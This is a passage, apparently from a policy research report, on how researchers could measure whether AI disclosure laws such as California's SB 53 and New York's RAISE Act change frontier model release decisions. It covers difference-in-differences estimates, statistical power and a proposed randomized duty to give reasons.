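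Researchers could improve on this by also following models that SB 53 doesn't cover because they took less computing power to train. Suppose that before 2026 developers changed 20% of their frontier releases after the first review and 10% of their smaller ones, and that afterwards the shares were 45% and 25%. Frontier releases rose by 25 percentage points and smaller ones by 15, so the estimated effect of the law is

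(45 − 20) − (25 − 10) = 10 percentage points.

Release decisions for smaller models show how much decisions for the most capable models would have changed without the requirement, if both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This assumption is doubtful after the summer of 2026, because the incidents gave companies more reason to worry about their most capable models.

There are also too few releases for a reliable statistical comparison. Researchers would need about 540 releases in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Even a 40-point effect would require about 30 in each. All frontier developers together would need many years to produce 540 comparable releases, so researchers would probably learn more from closely reading the drafts behind a few dozen decisions.

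New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could compare the share of releases that developers changed after the first review in the six months before that date with the share in the six months after. The main confounder is California's SB 53, which already requires similar disclosures from most of the same companies. Because developers' duties will hardly change in January, finding no difference would be weak evidence about whether disclosure works. Anthropic also intends to start training its next model that month and could end its pause in releases at any time, which could affect the comparison. The start date is more useful for studying the RAISE Act's provisions on accountability and liability that go beyond California's.

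Testing a duty to give reasons would require a legislature to create one, which it could do for a random half of frontier releases, selected when testing begins. The person who approves each selected release would have to publish signed reasons and answer a panel's questions. Researchers would compare how often developers changed the selected releases and the others after the first review. Random selection would spread incidents, politics and the models' abilities roughly evenly between the two groups. The main confounder would be learning within companies, because an executive who had faced the panel might prepare the next release more carefully even if it wasn't selected.
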